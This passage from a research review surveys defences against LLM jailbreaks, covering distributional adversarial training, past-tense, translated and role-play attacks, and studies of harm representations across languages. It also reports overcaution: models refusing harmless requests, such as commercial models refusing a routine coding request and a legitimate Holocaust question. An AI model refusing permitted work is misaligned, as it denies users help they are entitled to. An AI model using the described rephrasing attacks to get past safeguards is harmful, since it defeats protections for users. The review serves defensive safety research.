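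| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |

Earlier methods cut the success rate of most attacks to a few per cent but failed on 77% to 94% of requests under the diffusion prompts. With the new method, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests. Circuit breakers, which train a model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content, have a high XSTest score, but it is not comparable because XSTest was part of their training data.

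On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18%, compared with 93% for continuous adversarial training and 75% for *MixAT*.

The two sources of error need separate remedies. Training on diffusion prompts alone (the row without perturbations) gave the best protection against new diffusion prompts but left the model vulnerable to random typing changes. Training on perturbations alone protected against typing changes but left the model vulnerable to new diffusion prompts.

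Training on more prompts per behaviour also lowered the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama 3, from 54% with 1 prompt to 22% with 16. The table lists 32% for a model also trained on 16 prompts per behaviour. The models in this experiment scored only about 0.4 on XSTest, so some of their extra robustness may have come from refusing more often.

### Wider coverage or a better concept of harm

The diffusion attack uses the same kind of generator that produced the training data. The harmful requests used in training and in the attack came from different collections, so the model did not just memorise a list. But it may have learned to refuse prompts in the generator's style, as Redwood Research suspected that its injury classifier had learned the signs of an attack.

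On Llama 3, nearly all of the new method's advantage comes from this one attack. Against the other four, it did about as well as *MixAT*. A better concept of harm should have helped against more of the attacks. The model trained without perturbations still gave harmful answers to 88% of requests under random typing changes, even though it could evidently process the altered requests and the harm in them was the same.

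Another experiment compared training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour with training on the 16 least effective. The diffusion attack succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective. Both sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. But the least effective prompts had failed even against the undefended model, so training had little to correct, whichever explanation is right.

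A general tendency to refuse does not explain the gain over continuous adversarial training either. On Llama 3, both methods had the same XSTest score, but the diffusion attack succeeded on 88% of requests after continuous adversarial training and 32% after the other method. But XSTest consists of ordinary questions, and the model might refuse harmless prompts more often when they are written in the diffusion model's style. Researchers could check this by choosing a harmless reply and having the diffusion model write prompts for it.

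Hu and colleagues open their paper with past-tense and translated requests but tested neither. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* didn't test them either, and four of its six attacks add optimised strings. The past-tense test would be easy to run, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. Using Llama 3 8B would make it a fairly lenient test, because that was the most resistant model in their study, failing on 27% of requests.

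The 36% figure also depends on which attacks the researchers included. *MixAT* trains models on paraphrases with perturbations added. In its own tests, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 15% of requests against the version also trained on GCG strings. Hu and colleagues tested the released version of that model and found a 77% failure rate, mainly because they added diffusion prompts. Another new kind of prompt could similarly raise the failure rate of distributional adversarial training.

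### The cost in helpfulness

Distributional adversarial training lowered Llama 3's XSTest score from 0.66 to 0.46, the same score as with continuous adversarial training, so covering more prompts did not measurably lower it further. Qwen's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46 with distributional training, but only to 0.54 with continuous training. General knowledge scores hardly changed for Llama 3, but Qwen's fell by one to five percentage points on three tests.

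The loss of helpfulness may be larger than these scores suggest. *MixAT* reports that the original Llama 3 answered 98% of XSTest's harmless requests, while a version given continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the embeddings, answered 48%. The two papers evidently score the test differently, and *MixAT*'s comparison is the stricter one.

Perturbations seem to cause many of the refusals of harmless requests. In the *MixAT* experiments, Llama 3 answered 84% of harmless requests after training on paraphrases alone, but only 40% after training on paraphrases with perturbations. But training on paraphrases alone gave no protection against GCG, which succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for the original model.

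Developers can choose a different balance between robustness and helpfulness by changing the strength of the KL term and the number of search steps. When Hu and colleagues varied these settings, their method was more robust to diffusion prompts than earlier methods at every level of helpfulness they compared. With helpfulness close to the original model's, it was about as robust as the earlier methods were at their usual settings. This second result may be more useful to developers who can't accept many unnecessary refusals.

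### Harm that a model recognises but does not refuse

A failure on an unfamiliar phrasing does not have to mean that the model missed the harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which failed on 84% and 78% of past-tense requests. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning often noted that the request might be harmful, and the model then answered because it was about history. (Many of these answers were less detailed and less useful to an attacker.)

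Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for the same gap in translated requests. They tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by how much text each language has on the web. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with the most text, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in those with the least, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

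To test whether the models still recognised the harm, the researchers computed a direction from requests in the ten best-supported languages, using the same method as for the refusal direction in Llama 2. A request's position along this direction is its harmfulness score. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, so the direction affects refusal as well as predicting harm. The score also separated harmful from harmless requests in the least-supported languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time.

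But harmful requests in those languages had lower scores overall. Suppose a model refuses anything above 5, and harmful English requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. If the averages in Yoruba are 4 and −1, the score still separates the two, but most harmful requests fall below the threshold.

Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier on these activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. During generation, they strengthened the direction for requests the classifier called harmful and removed it for the others. This widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, without changing the model's weights. The model still answered some harmful requests, so a low score was not the only problem.

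*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is less hopeful. It concludes from correlational evidence that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to the representation of safety learned from English. Part of the disagreement may come from using English as the reference, whereas Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages. In two of their three models, removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing the English direction.

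If models already represent the harm in an unfamiliar phrasing, training on more phrasings could work by connecting that representation to refusal, without teaching the model a new concept. This would explain why 394 examples were enough to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. Measuring harmfulness scores for past-tense requests before and after distributional adversarial training would test this explanation directly.

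Other results differ on how well safety training transfers between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that it did not transfer reliably from English to other European languages, although a 70-billion-parameter model did much better than smaller ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four languages and tested on ten. Its gains extended to languages not used in training, which suggests that training does not always need to cover every language.

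### Refusals that depend on wording

Refusal training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of their harmless wording, which becomes a spurious feature. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harm from harmful training requests and kept everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. After safety training in which harmless examples carried 80% of the weight, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these rewritten requests, up from 4%. It refused 45% of the loosest paraphrases.

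Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to answer the rewritten requests. The model had refused 96% of ordinary maths problems when trained with about 22,000 general harmless examples, but it refused only 1% when trained with 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful ones. Success rates on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8%. The matched examples worked so well because they differ from the requests the model should refuse only in being harmless, which separates the two rules, as expected from the argument about dogs and artefacts.

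Commercial models have similar faults. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool that searches for prompts that make a model behave inappropriately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, and GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate question about the Holocaust. For four of the six commercial models they tested, all 75 prompts the search returned led to unwarranted refusals, but for Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% did. These figures measure how easily the search finds such failures, not how often users encounter them. The failures mostly persisted when the prompts were reworded.

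How a model trains on a set of phrasings also affects what it learns from them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used pairs of prompts that should get the same response, such as a harmful request and the same request inside a role-play. A frozen copy of the model sees the direct request, which it refuses. The model in training sees the disguised one and writes a reply, and for each word the loss is

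log P(word | disguised request) − log P_frozen(word | direct request)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a word in a harmful reply and the frozen copy assigns it 0.01, the loss for that word is about 3.9. Training reduces such differences until disguising a request no longer makes a harmful reply more likely.

Han and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals that the frozen copy had written in advance. Both methods trained on 100 harmful requests and were tested on 100 others, with an attacker trained separately against each model. The new method resisted about 99% of the attacks, and ordinary fine-tuning resisted fewer. (The size of the gap is unclear because ordinary fine-tuning resisted 87% of attacks according to the abstract, but 87% got through according to the introduction.) In a test of how often models adopt a user's wrong answer, the rate fell from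 15.4% to 11.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 8.1% with the new method. Both methods used the same training pairs, so the difference comes from the training method's inductive bias. Han and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning's tendency to memorise the surface forms of its examples.
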